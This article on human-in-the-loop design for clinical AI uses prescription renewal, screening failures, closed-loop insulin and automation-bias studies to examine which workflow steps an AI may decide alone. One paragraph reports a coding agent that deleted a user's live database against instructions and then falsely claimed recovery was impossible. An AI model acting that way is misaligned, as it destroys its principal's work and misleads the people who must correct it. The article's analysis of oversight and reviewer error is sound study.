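# Human-in-the-loop design: which steps of a workflow an AI may decide alone

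## What it means for an AI to decide a step alone

Human-in-the-loop design builds a person's judgement into a process that software otherwise runs. Repeat prescriptions are an everyday example in medicine. A patient who takes the same blood-pressure tablet every day asks for another two months' supply. An AI system searches the patient's record, finds no reason to refuse and classes the request as safe to renew. The prescription can then go straight to the pharmacy or wait for a doctor to review it. Someone has to decide in advance which of these will happen for every request of that kind.

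Human review takes up clinicians' time and delays treatment. Pharmacies in England dispense over a billion prescriptions a year, and 77% of them are repeats, according to Pharmacy.biz's *New repeat prescribing toolkit to improve patient care, reduce medicine waste*. If a doctor spent one minute on each repeat, that would take roughly 13 million hours a year. In MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop*, Paul Testa of the New York hospital system NYU Langone says it takes six to nine months to bring a patient to a target blood pressure, largely because each small change of dose requires another contact with a clinician. (His hospital has built an AI assistant for this job, so he is not neutral.) But without review, a wrong renewal reaches the patient unchecked. Whether review is worth the time and delay depends on the step.

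### The renewal in six steps

A step is one unit of a workflow, with an input, an output and an effect on what follows. A generic renewal has six.

| Step | What enters | What leaves | What takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The patient's message: medicine, dose, pharmacy | A request attached to one patient's record | The case exists; if it sits on the wrong record, every later step goes wrong |
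| 2. Retrieval of records | The patient's identity and the medicine | A summary: current medicines, last issue, test results, last visit | Later steps work from this summary |
| 3. Screening questions | The summary, and the patient's answers about symptoms and other medicines | A list of warning signs, possibly empty | An empty list marks the case as routine |
| 4. Decision | The summary and the warning signs | Renew, refuse or escalate | A renewal opens the way to step 5; a refusal stops the supply; an escalation puts the case in a person's queue |
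| 5. Transmission | The renewed prescription | An electronic order at the pharmacy | The pharmacy can dispense the medicine |
| 6. Follow-up | Dispensing records, dates of tests due, new messages | A reminder, a recall or a block on the next renewal | A missed test or a side effect comes to light, or does not |

Escalation means that the system hands a case to a person because a rule or a confidence threshold requires it.

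Real services follow roughly the same outline. In *External prescription circulation and chronic medication refills via internet hospital*, a study from eastern China, patients verify their identity through a hospital's account on the messaging app WeChat and submit the diagnosis, drug and dose. A doctor on duty reviews the request, and the prescription then goes electronically to a pharmacy. In the two American hospital systems covered by *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management*, software passes each request to staff, who compare it with the list of active medicines and check that laboratory results are up to date.

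Much of the screening is quite mechanical. *Top Tips for Managing Repeat Prescriptions for Primary Care* (2021), from South West London ICB, a regional planning body of England's National Health Service (NHS), tells staff to check whether the item is on the repeat list, whether the directions are clear, and when the patient last received it and how much. NHS Dorset's *Wessex edited, summary version of the RCGP RPS Repeat Prescribing Toolkit* (2025) gives examples of requests that do not fit the usual process: the patient has ordered too early, is missing an essential blood test, or has not had the medicine for months.

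Under the same guide, the prescriber decides whether a medicine may go on repeat, how long the authorisation lasts, and under what conditions the medicine should not be reissued. An ordinary renewal therefore stays within limits a person has already set, and an AI that applies those limits has a much narrower job than one that reconsiders the treatment.

Refusals have effects too. A patient with epilepsy may run out of tablets if the system turns down their request, so an AI cannot always refuse safely without supervision.

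### Four functions, each with its own level

The six steps are specific to this workflow. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a more general division into four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the renewal, gathering is mostly step 2, analysis step 3, choice step 4 and action step 5.

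A ten-level scale describes the degree of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. In the prescription renewal, an AI at level 5 prepares the prescription and sends it if the doctor approves. At level 6 it sends the prescription at five o'clock unless the doctor stops it. At level 7 it sends the prescription and notifies the doctor afterwards. At level 8 the doctor finds out only by asking, and at level 9 only if the system's own criteria call for a notice. At level 10 the system acts without regard to any person.

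A workflow can rank high on this scale for one function and low for another. *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes a project that began in 2022 at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Before the project, software automatically delivered renewal requests to the doctor's electronic inbox, but without the latest blood pressure, the last visit or the relevant laboratory results, so the doctor had to look these up by hand. The project set out to automate that lookup.

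CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper from the British professional body for ergonomics, outlines a more deliberate mix of human and AI decisions for an ambulance call centre. A call handler questions the caller while an AI transcribes. The AI then ranks the symptoms by itself but only suggests a priority for the call, which the handler accepts or rejects. Once the handler accepts, the AI dispatches the ambulance. The level of automation therefore has to be described separately for each function.

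### In, on and out of the loop

The term "human in the loop" is older than the systems it now describes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the language of loops to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. The weapons debate produced an early strict definition. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) cites the 2012 wording of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, under which a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.

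When these terms are applied to a clinic, a *human in the loop* must approve or make the decision on each case before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* watches the AI act and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, the AI acts and nobody reviews or watches. A diagram by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) divides clinical decision support in nearly the same way.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that being "in" the loop differs in kind from being "on" it, although the two positions are adjacent on the ten-level scale. A person in the loop has to contribute before the process can produce a decision. A person on the loop can redirect the process, but it runs without them. The change comes between level 5, where the person must approve, and level 6, where they can veto.

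One way to tell whether a practice has a gate or a switch is to ask what would happen if the doctor were ill for a day. If renewals need the doctor's approval, as with a gate, they would pile up. A switch only lets the doctor stop them, so they would all go out at five o'clock without the doctor seeing them.

The timing of the review also matters. A doctor who signs off the whole day's renewals in one sitting, before any of them leaves the building, is still reviewing before release, while one who goes through last week's log is reviewing after it. Baum and Laux point out that review after release changes how the system behaves in future but not the decision already made. It helps a patient who has the wrong tablets at home only if someone also acts on what the doctor finds in the log.

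Some sources use "human-in-the-loop" more loosely. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies it to systems in which the AI makes the decisions and people step in only for exceptions and high-risk cases. Under the stricter definition, most cases in such a system have no human in the loop. The looser usage is common, so a hospital buying a product with "a human in the loop" should ask whether every case waits for a person or only those the software selects.

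### Advice, approval and unreviewed decisions

Three arrangements look alike from outside, since in each of them an AI produces something and a doctor is somewhere nearby.

An AI *decides a step alone* when its decision takes effect without a person first judging that case. A person remains in the loop when the AI gives advice or prepares a decision for approval. An AI giving advice might put a note beside a prescription request, such as "potassium last checked 14 months ago". The note has no effect unless the doctor acts on it, and the doctor still has to reach a decision from scratch. If the AI instead completes the prescription for approval, the doctor can agree with a click but has to do more work to disagree.

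The middle arrangement is the unstable one. A physician interviewed for *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* said that a doctor can authorise five medications with one click if they "have been queued up properly". This may be sound, because staff have already checked the list and the laboratory results, and the click doesn't show how long the doctor looked beforehand. But the doctor may also be approving five decisions that nobody has weighed. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents (systems that carry out many actions in a row) stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, has a similar effect.

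*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that when approvals at banks and similar firms are a formality, the system has more autonomy than the written policy states, and that anyone who claims people are in control should show how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted by testers. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, someone who must click "approve" is causally in the loop however carelessly they click, but the click alone does not amount to oversight. An AI decides alone when no person has judged the case, so it is effectively deciding alone when a reviewer approves by reflex.

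A person can also sign off after an AI has already made the important decision. CIEHF describes IDx-DR, an American system that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. A general practitioner can refer a patient on a positive result without interpreting the photographs, so the device alone makes the finding that the referral is based on.

### Two cases in which a person signs and the AI has still decided

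Suppose the patient asking for blood-pressure tablets takes ramipril, a drug that can raise blood potassium. Last week another hospital measured a dangerously high level and reported it in a scanned letter. The AI that prepares the summary leaves the letter out, with no sign that anything is missing. The doctor reads the summary carefully, sees nothing unusual and approves the renewal.

A conscientious doctor was in the loop at step 4, but the AI decided step 2 alone. Its output amounted to a claim that these were the records that mattered, and that claim took effect when the doctor relied on it. According to Baum and Laux, whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process is being considered. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene.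 The driver's role differs for each function, just as the doctor's role differs for each step of a renewal.

The doctor was free to open the full record, so the summary was only advice if doctors at that practice routinely do so. If the summary exists so that they don't have to, nobody has time to open the record, and the summary is more than advice. Mitchell and colleagues hold that a human in the loop is worth having only if that person can see independently what the system is doing. Requests under the Mayo Clinic's old process lacked far more information than this summary did, but a doctor could see that the blood pressure was missing and go and find it. When a summary leaves something out without any sign of it, the doctor has no reason to look. A summary that listed the documents it had left out would show the doctor the gap, but it would take longer to read.

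Baum and Laux use "decision" for whatever a process puts out, so a dropped letter counts as one even if it was a plain software fault. This broad usage is right for this purpose because the patient's potassium is the same either way.

The other case involves no missing information. An AI sorts the escalated requests by urgency, and a doctor works down the list. There are sixty requests, and she can handle forty a day. Every patient eventually gets a decision from a doctor who has read the file, but the bottom twenty wait until tomorrow, or longer if new requests keep being ranked above them. One of those twenty is about to run out of insulin. No person judged that this patient could wait, because the AI's order took effect as soon as the doctor started at the top of the list.

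Baum and Laux note that, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. They treat the legal question as separate from the causal one, and a place in a queue is not a credit score. Still, the two are closely alike, because in both a number offered as an aid to someone else's judgement can settle the outcome before that person considers the case.

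A queue in order of arrival would also make somebody wait, but a person chose that rule and can explain whom it affects and how. A practice can recover part of this control without sorting the list by hand. Baum and Laux count it as a form of being on the loop when a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on what happens. For example, a practice might require that no request for insulin wait past the end of the day, whatever its rank. The AI would then still order the queue alone within that limit, provided the practice has enough doctors to meet it.

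## Why clinical errors are harder to undo than software errors

A medical practice that lets an AI renew prescriptions alone will sometimes send out a wrong one. How serious the error is depends partly on whether anyone can correct it. Consumer software companies assume they can usually correct their errors, so they readily change their products every few days. That assumption depends on conditions that medicine often lacks.

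### How a software company recovers

Suppose an online shop rewrites its checkout page. In a *staged release*, the company gives the new page to 1% of customers and adds more only while nothing goes wrong. A live log records every failed payment. If failures jump from one in a thousand to one in fifty, an engineer can see this within minutes and restore the old page for everyone, which is called a *rollback*. The company then refunds the customers who paid twice.

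Recovery can go badly in software too. A log helps only if the failure leaves a trace. If a new order page drops one item from each order without an error message, the log looks normal, and the company hears about the fault from angry customers a week later. A rollback helps only if the old version still works. A refund works because money makes up for lost money almost perfectly.

### What changes when the error reaches a patient

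A general practice can restore an old version of its software as easily as a shop can, but this doesn't undo the effects of a drug a patient has already taken. For example, an AI summary might leave out a scanned letter containing a dangerous potassium result for a patient on ramipril. The practice discovers the fault and restores the previous version the same afternoon, so the next patient's summary is complete. But the first patient has been taking the tablets for three weeks, and a high potassium level can stop the heart with little warning.

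Other errors do their harm years later. Statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce the chance of a heart attack over a decade or more. A patient who should have been given a statin but wasn't feels no different a year later. If the patient eventually has a heart attack, the practice may already have replaced the software that made the mistake.

A bad clinical outcome is also easy to attribute to the patient's illness. When a payment fails, the shop knows that something broke, because payments normally succeed. When an 84-year-old with heart failure becomes tired and confused after a wrong prescription renewal, her family and her doctor may conclude, perhaps correctly, that her heart is getting worse. Only a comparison across many patients would show that confusion had become more common since the AI took over renewals.

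If an AI chose patients' doses, nobody could say which patients it had harmed, because a doctor who sees what happened to a patient on the wrong dose can't see how the same patient would have done that month on the right one. An online shop can retry a failed payment, and it can compare an old page with a new one by showing each to half its customers. A randomised trial can estimate the average difference between two groups of patients, but it takes years and doesn't show what would have happened to an individual patient.

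A missed diagnosis is even harder to notice because it produces no event. If an AI wrongly finds no warning signs in a patient's answers, it outputs an empty list, which looks the same as a correct empty list.

Wrong entries also spread. Suppose an AI files a diagnosis of asthma in the wrong patient's record. A referral letter repeats it, and the hospital copies it into its own system. When an AI next summarizes the patient's history, asthma appears in two places, which looks like confirmation. Correcting the original entry does not correct the copies.

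### Two clocks

The *recovery window* is the time after an error during which its harm can still be prevented or reversed. One clock measures how much of that window remains. The other measures how long people take to find the error and do something about it. They avert the harm only if

time to detect + time to act < recovery window.

The time people take to act on a finding is easy to overlook. A hospital laboratory may find a dangerous potassium level within an hour of receiving the blood, but if the result reaches the practice on Friday evening and nobody opens it until Tuesday, the patient has gone almost four more days without help. Errors of the same kind also vary, so a designer needs the probability, *q*, that people find one in time. This probability is part of the loss formula used to decide which steps need a human.

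Three errors show how differently the clocks can run. The times are rough and illustrative.

| Error | Time to detect | Time to act | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine blood-pressure check booked for the wrong day | Hours or days, when the patient objects or arrives | Minutes, to rebook | Weeks |
| Too much propofol, a short-acting anaesthetic, in an operating theatre | About a minute, from the monitors and the patient's breathing | Seconds, to stop the drug and support breathing | A few minutes without oxygen |
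| A cancer missed on a screening image | Months or years, until symptoms or the next screen | Weeks, for tests and treatment | Unknown, and different for each tumour |

Booking an appointment two weeks late is an ordinary software error if the date is flexible and the person affected can see the mistake. It is more serious if the appointment was an urgent one for suspected cancer, because the error then delays a diagnosis.

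Propofol leaves by far the least time of the three to correct an error, yet an anaesthetist can usually correct an overdose without lasting harm. The drug's effect fades within minutes once the infusion stops, and someone with the right equipment is beside the patient. At home, with no monitor and nobody to help with breathing, the same dose could easily kill the patient.

England invites women for breast screening every three years, so a cancer missed at one screen may not be found until the next. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* puts the number of interval cancers, which appear between two screens, at about 6,000 a year in England. In about 4,800 of these women, the earlier screen showed no sign of cancer. The other 1,200 had a cancer that the screen did not pick up, usually because the changes were hard to see without hindsight. So even after the diagnosis,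 specialists have to review the old images to judge whether anyone made a mistake.

### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

General practitioners (GPs) in England have used the QRISK2 calculator to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, which helps them decide whether to offer a statin. The company TPP built the calculator into SystmOne, its patient-record system. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the tool lacked some clinical codes and had mistakes in the translation between QRISK2's codes and SystmOne's. Some patients' scores came out too high and others too low.

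The fault arose when the calculator filled in its form automatically from the patient's record. Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to practices, that doctors could avoid it by clearing the form and typing in the history by hand. Few would have had a reason to do so, because a wrong score was still a plausible percentage. TPP described the calculator as an advisory tool, so there was a doctor in the loop for every patient.

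Some of the calculator's scores had been wrong since 2009. TPP identified the errors about seven years later, in April 2016, but Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* quotes GP leaders as saying that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before that. The tool kept producing scores under a warning message until May, when TPP disabled it on the instructions of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The regulator said it would investigate whether the tool should have stayed in use for so long.

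The count of affected patients grew as the search went further back in time. Pulse first reported lists of about 20 patients for each GP partner in 2,500 practices, but those lists went back only to October 2015. In June TPP put the total at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 patients in each of 2,600 practices. MHRA (2016) referred to "a limited number of patients" and called the risk low. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because NHS England wrote that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small in tests, and that the main danger was to patients whose correction moved them across a treatment threshold. But a low average risk does not rule out serious harm to individuals, such as a patient who went without a statin for six years and had a stroke in the seventh.

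TPP repaired the software by June 2016, but the wrong scores stayed in patients' records, as NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) acknowledges. Practices had to go through their lists, decide who needed a new treatment plan and contact those patients. NHS England's programme for this work, for which TPP paid £6.50 per affected patient, ran from February to October 2017, so the deadline for starting any new treatment was 16 months after the repair. A national body also had to trace patients who had moved to practices that used other systems and send their old and new scores to their current doctors.

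Recalculating the scores could not recover the missing history either. The new scores used current data, so a higher score might reflect the old fault or the patient's increased age. If a patient already taking a statin now scored below 10%, the threshold for offering the drug, the original prescription might have been a mistake, or the statin might have lowered the patient's cholesterol and therefore the score. NHS England's clinical directors advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew their correct "untreated" score. The patients could then stay on the drug or try stopping.

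### Missing invitations for breast screening

On 2 May 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a computer algorithm failure had left an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 without an invitation to their final breast screening since 2009. Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) reported a first estimate that 135 to 270 of them had their lives shortened. The official inquiry, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), later found that the announcement had overstated the scale and given the wrong cause.

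The cause was mostly a mismatch between a national specification and the screening software. The software selected women by calendar year of birth, so a woman's last invitation came in the year she turned 68, 69 or 70. In November 2013 a new specification required screening every 36 months until a woman's 71st birthday. A woman with a December birthday might have been screened in January of the year she turned 68, when she was still 67. Three years later she was 70 and the specification entitled her to another screen, but the software left her out because she would turn 71 that December.

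Nobody had changed the software to match or told the local screening units about a new rule. As far as the inquiry could establish, nobody had meant to make one. None of the organisations involved could explain how the document had been approved. The algorithm, part of a research trial called AgeX, had worked as its designers intended.

Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) also names this mismatch as the principal cause. It describes the result as a system failure to offer over 120,000 women their final screen, whereas the inquiry thought that on one reading of the policy there had been no incident.

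How long the error lasted therefore depends on how it is defined. According to the first announcement, it lasted from 2009 to early 2018. The mismatch dates only from the 2013 specification, but the upper age limit had been vague since the programme began in 1988.

Public Health England discovered the problem during a check made for another purpose. A computer system introduced in 2016 had given the agency its first national view of when women were screened. In late 2017, staff checking nine units they had withdrawn from the AgeX trial noticed odd ages among the women the system had excluded. One local unit had noticed something similar in March 2017 and asked the supplier to change the algorithm. The supplier replied, correctly, that the algorithm was doing what it had been set up to do.

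Women aged 70 made up too small a share of the total for their absence to stand out in the routine figures. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of health screening* (2019) reports NHS England's view that its national performance data would probably not reveal omissions even on this scale. Specifying how failures will be detected includes choosing measurements and alarm thresholds that would reveal such omissions.

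After the discovery, officials struggled to establish how many women it concerned.

| Date | Number of women | What the number covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | About 206,000 | An estimate from roughly 30% of screening centres |
| 2 May 2018 | 450,000 | The highest possible number, including women who had moved or died |
| June 2018 | 195,565 or 174,000 | Later data; the inquiry attributes both figures to the announcement of 4 June |
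| Later in 2018 | About 122,000 | Women who then received the offer of an extra screen |
| December 2018 | About 5,000 | Women who had missed an invitation that they should have had in any case |

The last group had missed a screen because of staff errors with two awkward computer systems, delays at screening units and, for a few, the way the algorithm calculated age. Most of the others counted as having missed one only under the wording of the 2013 document, and many had reached the age in question before that document existed.

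The estimate of deaths fell as well. Parallel Parliament's *Independent Breast Screening Review* (2018), which reproduces a ministerial statement, gives a revised estimate that the incident may have shortened the lives of zero to 34 women. These numbers came from averages, since nobody could observe what an extra screen would have done. The BMJ showed how to get close to the first estimate using the screening programme's claim that it prevented one early death per 1,400 screens. Dividing 450,000 by 1,400 gives about 321, or about 225 if 70% of the women had accepted the invitation. But the epidemiologist Paul Pharoah told the journal that there was no evidence on the effect of missing one screen at the end of twenty years.

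The AgeX trial may eventually supply some. It compares women who receive an extra invitation with similar women who do not. The University of Oxford expects to publish its first results on deaths in 2027–28 and its final analysis in 2032–33. So fourteen years or more may pass between the announcement and a good estimate of how much one extra screen helps women of about that age.

The remedy was catch-up screening. Women under 72 received an automatic invitation, and older women could ask for one. Local units worked evenings and weekends to fit them in. A scan in 2018 could still find a cancer, possibly in time for treatment to help, but it could not give a woman the diagnosis she might have had three years earlier.

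The correction also caused harm. Tens of thousands of women received a letter saying they might have missed a screen to which, according to the inquiry, they had never been entitled. Some became severely anxious. More time to investigate would have spared them, but the women who did need a scan would have waited longer. In the inquiry's account, Public Health England was both slow and hasty, because it told ministers two months after declaring an incident and still didn't understand the cause.

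A failure in cervical screening the same year was detected in months rather than years. Between January and June 2018, 43,220 women received no invitation letter and 4,508 received no results letter. The National Audit Office credits a hospital manager in the north-east of England with raising the alarm, so the faster detection depended on one attentive person. The problem has continued. In 2025, the Royal College of General Practitioners responded to a new ministerial statement about people who may have missed screening because of errors in GP registration (RCGP, 2025).

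### Software actions with no way back

Both failures began in ordinary software, and both caused harm that fixing the software could not undo. The same can happen without any clinical decision. In a statement to Parliament, *Monday 2nd July 2018*, Doyle-Price (2018) described another defect involving TPP. Some 150,000 patients had objected to their confidential health data being shared, but their objections never reached NHS Digital, the body that distributed it. For more than two years, NHS Digital released data without honouring those objections. Its staff could exclude the patients from future releases, but could not erase what recipients had already learned from earlier ones.

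AI agents can now take such steps on their own. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. The deletion was reversible only because a usable copy existed.

An agent that mistakenly sends an email, publishes a password or pays a stranger may leave its owner worse off than a patient whose doctor prescribes the wrong skin cream. A designer can't judge whether a deletion can be undone without knowing who keeps the backups and whether anyone has tested them.

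### Closed-loop insulin delivery

In *closed-loop insulin delivery*, a controller adjusts an insulin pump without a person approving each dose, even though dosing errors can be dangerous. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin because they make almost none of this hormone, which lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which can become an emergency over hours or days, while too much can make a person confused or unconscious much sooner.

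A typical loop works like this:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, commonly every five minutes.
2. The controller uses recent readings, and the insulin still active in the body, to forecast where glucose is heading.
3. It raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin for the next few minutes, within limits on how much it may give.
4. The next reading shows whether glucose is moving as forecast, and the controller adjusts again.

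The controller gets a reading every five minutes, so it makes 288 such decisions a day. No doctor could approve them all, and waiting for approval would make most of them useless.

Each dose is irreversible because the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, and that insulin keeps working for hours. But keeping each dose small makes the treatment as a whole nearly reversible. If the controller gives slightly too much, the sensor usually detects the falling glucose while there is still time to stop the pump and for the person to eat sugar. The loop keeps the time needed to detect and act on an error short compared with the recovery window. A single large injection based on the same faulty forecast would not offer this protection.

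In the common hybrid systems, the user still tells the controller about meals, because glucose rises after eating faster than the pump can respond. The user also replaces the sensor and tubing, answers alarms and treats low glucose. A clinician usually helps choose the settings. The user is therefore on the loop for small adjustments and in the loop for large mealtime doses.

If the sensor signal disappears, the pump typically falls back to a preset rate, and the user measures glucose with a finger-prick and decides on any extra insulin. The controller does not detect some faults. When the tubing comes loose, the pump may continue to count insulin as delivered while none enters the body. Glucose rises, and the controller responds with more insulin, which also fails to reach the body. The user has to recognise the fault and inject by hand, so the fallback needs spare supplies and a person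 who still knows how to manage without the machine.

Randomised trials have repeatedly found that people with type 1 diabetes spend more of the day within their target glucose range on these systems than when they control a pump themselves. Few other treatments have reached this stage. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) analysed 8,532 AI-related trials on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 184, about 2%, tested systems that could change treatment without a person reviewing each decision. Of those, 125 (68%) concerned glucose. The next largest group, with ten trials, was closed-loop anaesthesia and sedation. Other trials tested systems that adjust oxygen for premature babies or drugs that support blood pressure.

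These counts are approximate. Rokach used language models to find and classify the trials, and elsewhere he puts the glucose trials at about 130. A registered trial also doesn't prove that a system works. But small classification errors can't explain such a strong concentration. Rokach attributes it to three decades of work on control methods, an established route to US regulatory approval, and a well-defined quantity to control. Glucose, oxygen and depth of anaesthesia all give a controller a continuous signal it can use to correct itself, which few other parts of medicine do.

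The insulin systems also moved into people's homes gradually, going from closely supervised feasibility studies to approved home use over more than twenty years. That staged release was slower than an online shop would accept. One recent trial goes further than most of these systems. It compares experienced anaesthetists with a learning algorithm that controls sedation during surgical abortion, without a doctor making the moment-to-moment dosing decisions. The algorithm adapts its policy to the patient's responses, so its behaviour is harder to specify in advance than a conventional insulin controller's.

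Reversibility depends more on the particular action and how it is monitored than on the sector. An electronic prescription is easy to cancel until the pharmacy dispenses it. After that, someone has to reach the patient. A practice can also make a renewal more reversible. For the patient on ramipril, it could issue two weeks' tablets instead of two months' and require a potassium test in the first few days. A wrong renewal would then do less damage before someone noticed it, but the patient would need more blood tests and someone at the practice would have to read the results.

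## How many AI errors a human reviewer catches

A doctor who checks every renewal before release protects patients only if she notices the errors. In one experiment, the least experienced radiologists corrected about one in five wrong suggestions. Other reviewers have done better but still missed many errors.

### The reviewer as a detector

Two rates measure how well a reviewer performs. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. The *miscorrection rate*, *s*, is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. They correspond to how often a blood test detects disease in sick patients and how often it wrongly flags healthy ones.

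Suppose an AI prepares 1,000 prescription renewals and gets 20 wrong. A doctor who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct renewals fixes 12 of the errors and misses 8. She also introduces errors into about 10 of the 980 correct renewals, perhaps by stopping a drug that the patient needs. Patients receive about 18 wrong decisions, compared with 20 without review. The review may still be worthwhile, because the errors she fixed may have been far more dangerous than the ones she introduced.

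The practice can't calculate either rate from its own records. The doctor changed 22 renewals and approved 978, but the log doesn't record which changes were right or how many errors remain among the approvals. A careful doctor reviewing an excellent AI and a careless doctor reviewing a poor one could both have an approval rate of 98%.

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers must know which outputs are wrong, so they usually insert the errors themselves. The reviewers must not know which cases contain an error, because a doctor who suspects one was planted reads more carefully than usual.

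A study also needs people who judge the same cases without AI. If radiologists overlook 60% of the cancers that an AI overlooked, they may be trusting the AI too much, or those cancers may be nearly invisible. Only readings without the AI can distinguish between these explanations.

The number of inserted errors also affects how precisely a reviewer's catch rate can be estimated. If a doctor catches 35 out of 50, the best estimate of her catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Most of the experiments have used far fewer errors per person, so they give better estimates for groups of reviewers than for individuals.

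### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

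| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is roughly the catch rate, and the middle column gives a rough miscorrection rate. The radiologists departed from a correct suggestion in 18% to 20% of cases. That rate seems high, probably because BI-RADS has neighbouring categories on which radiologists can reasonably disagree. Reviewers should make fewer such changes when a renewal is simply right or wrong.

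More experienced radiologists made fewer errors, but even the very experienced group misread more than half of the cases in which the AI's suggestion was misleading. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which would mean calling healthy women back for more tests.

These percentages don't transfer directly to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists were responding to supposed AI advice, since no working tool was involved. Three in ten suggestions were wrong, and a hospital would probably switch off a real system with that record. No one read the same mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong by themselves.

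In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool. The tool itself had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

On cancers the AI failed to mark, the experienced readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

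The readers did better with the AI than without it on normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing a median of 39% instead of 21%. So the catch rate was 39% for both kinds of AI error, but the AI had made the readers somewhat better at dismissing false alarms and much worse at catching the other kind. The readers may have improved on false alarms because they took low suspicion scores from the tool as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the study, describes a normal mammogram on which the tool marked three areas, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on that image without the AI, but only two did with it.

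This was a small pilot study. Every reader did the unaided round first, so some of the change could come from seeing the cases a second time. The researchers had also included AI errors in almost half of the set. Even so, a fall of 32 percentage points among specialists who do this work every week is hard to attribute to a lack of competence.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model gives advice in fluent text, often with reasons. Doctors might find this easier to challenge than a mark on an image, or the reasons might make a wrong answer more convincing. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of how doctors respond to such advice.

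The trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with access to ordinary medical resources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

In the published results of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

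Those averages mix flawed cases with sound ones. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole loss came from the altered ones, and the physicians named the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those. This suggests that they caught a larger share of errors than the radiologists did. But the physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, had just been trained, and saw recommendations that were wrong half the time.

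Because the comparison group received correct AI advice rather than none, the trial shows how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with correct advice. It does not show whether the flawed advice left them worse off than having no AI.

### Harmful recommendations in Kenyan clinics

Experiments with written cases don't show how clinicians handle AI advice when the patient is in the room. Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinicians an AI adviser inside the electronic health record. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe independently. After writing up a patient, a clinician could click a button to send the notes to GPT-4o, then read its advice and decide whether to follow it.

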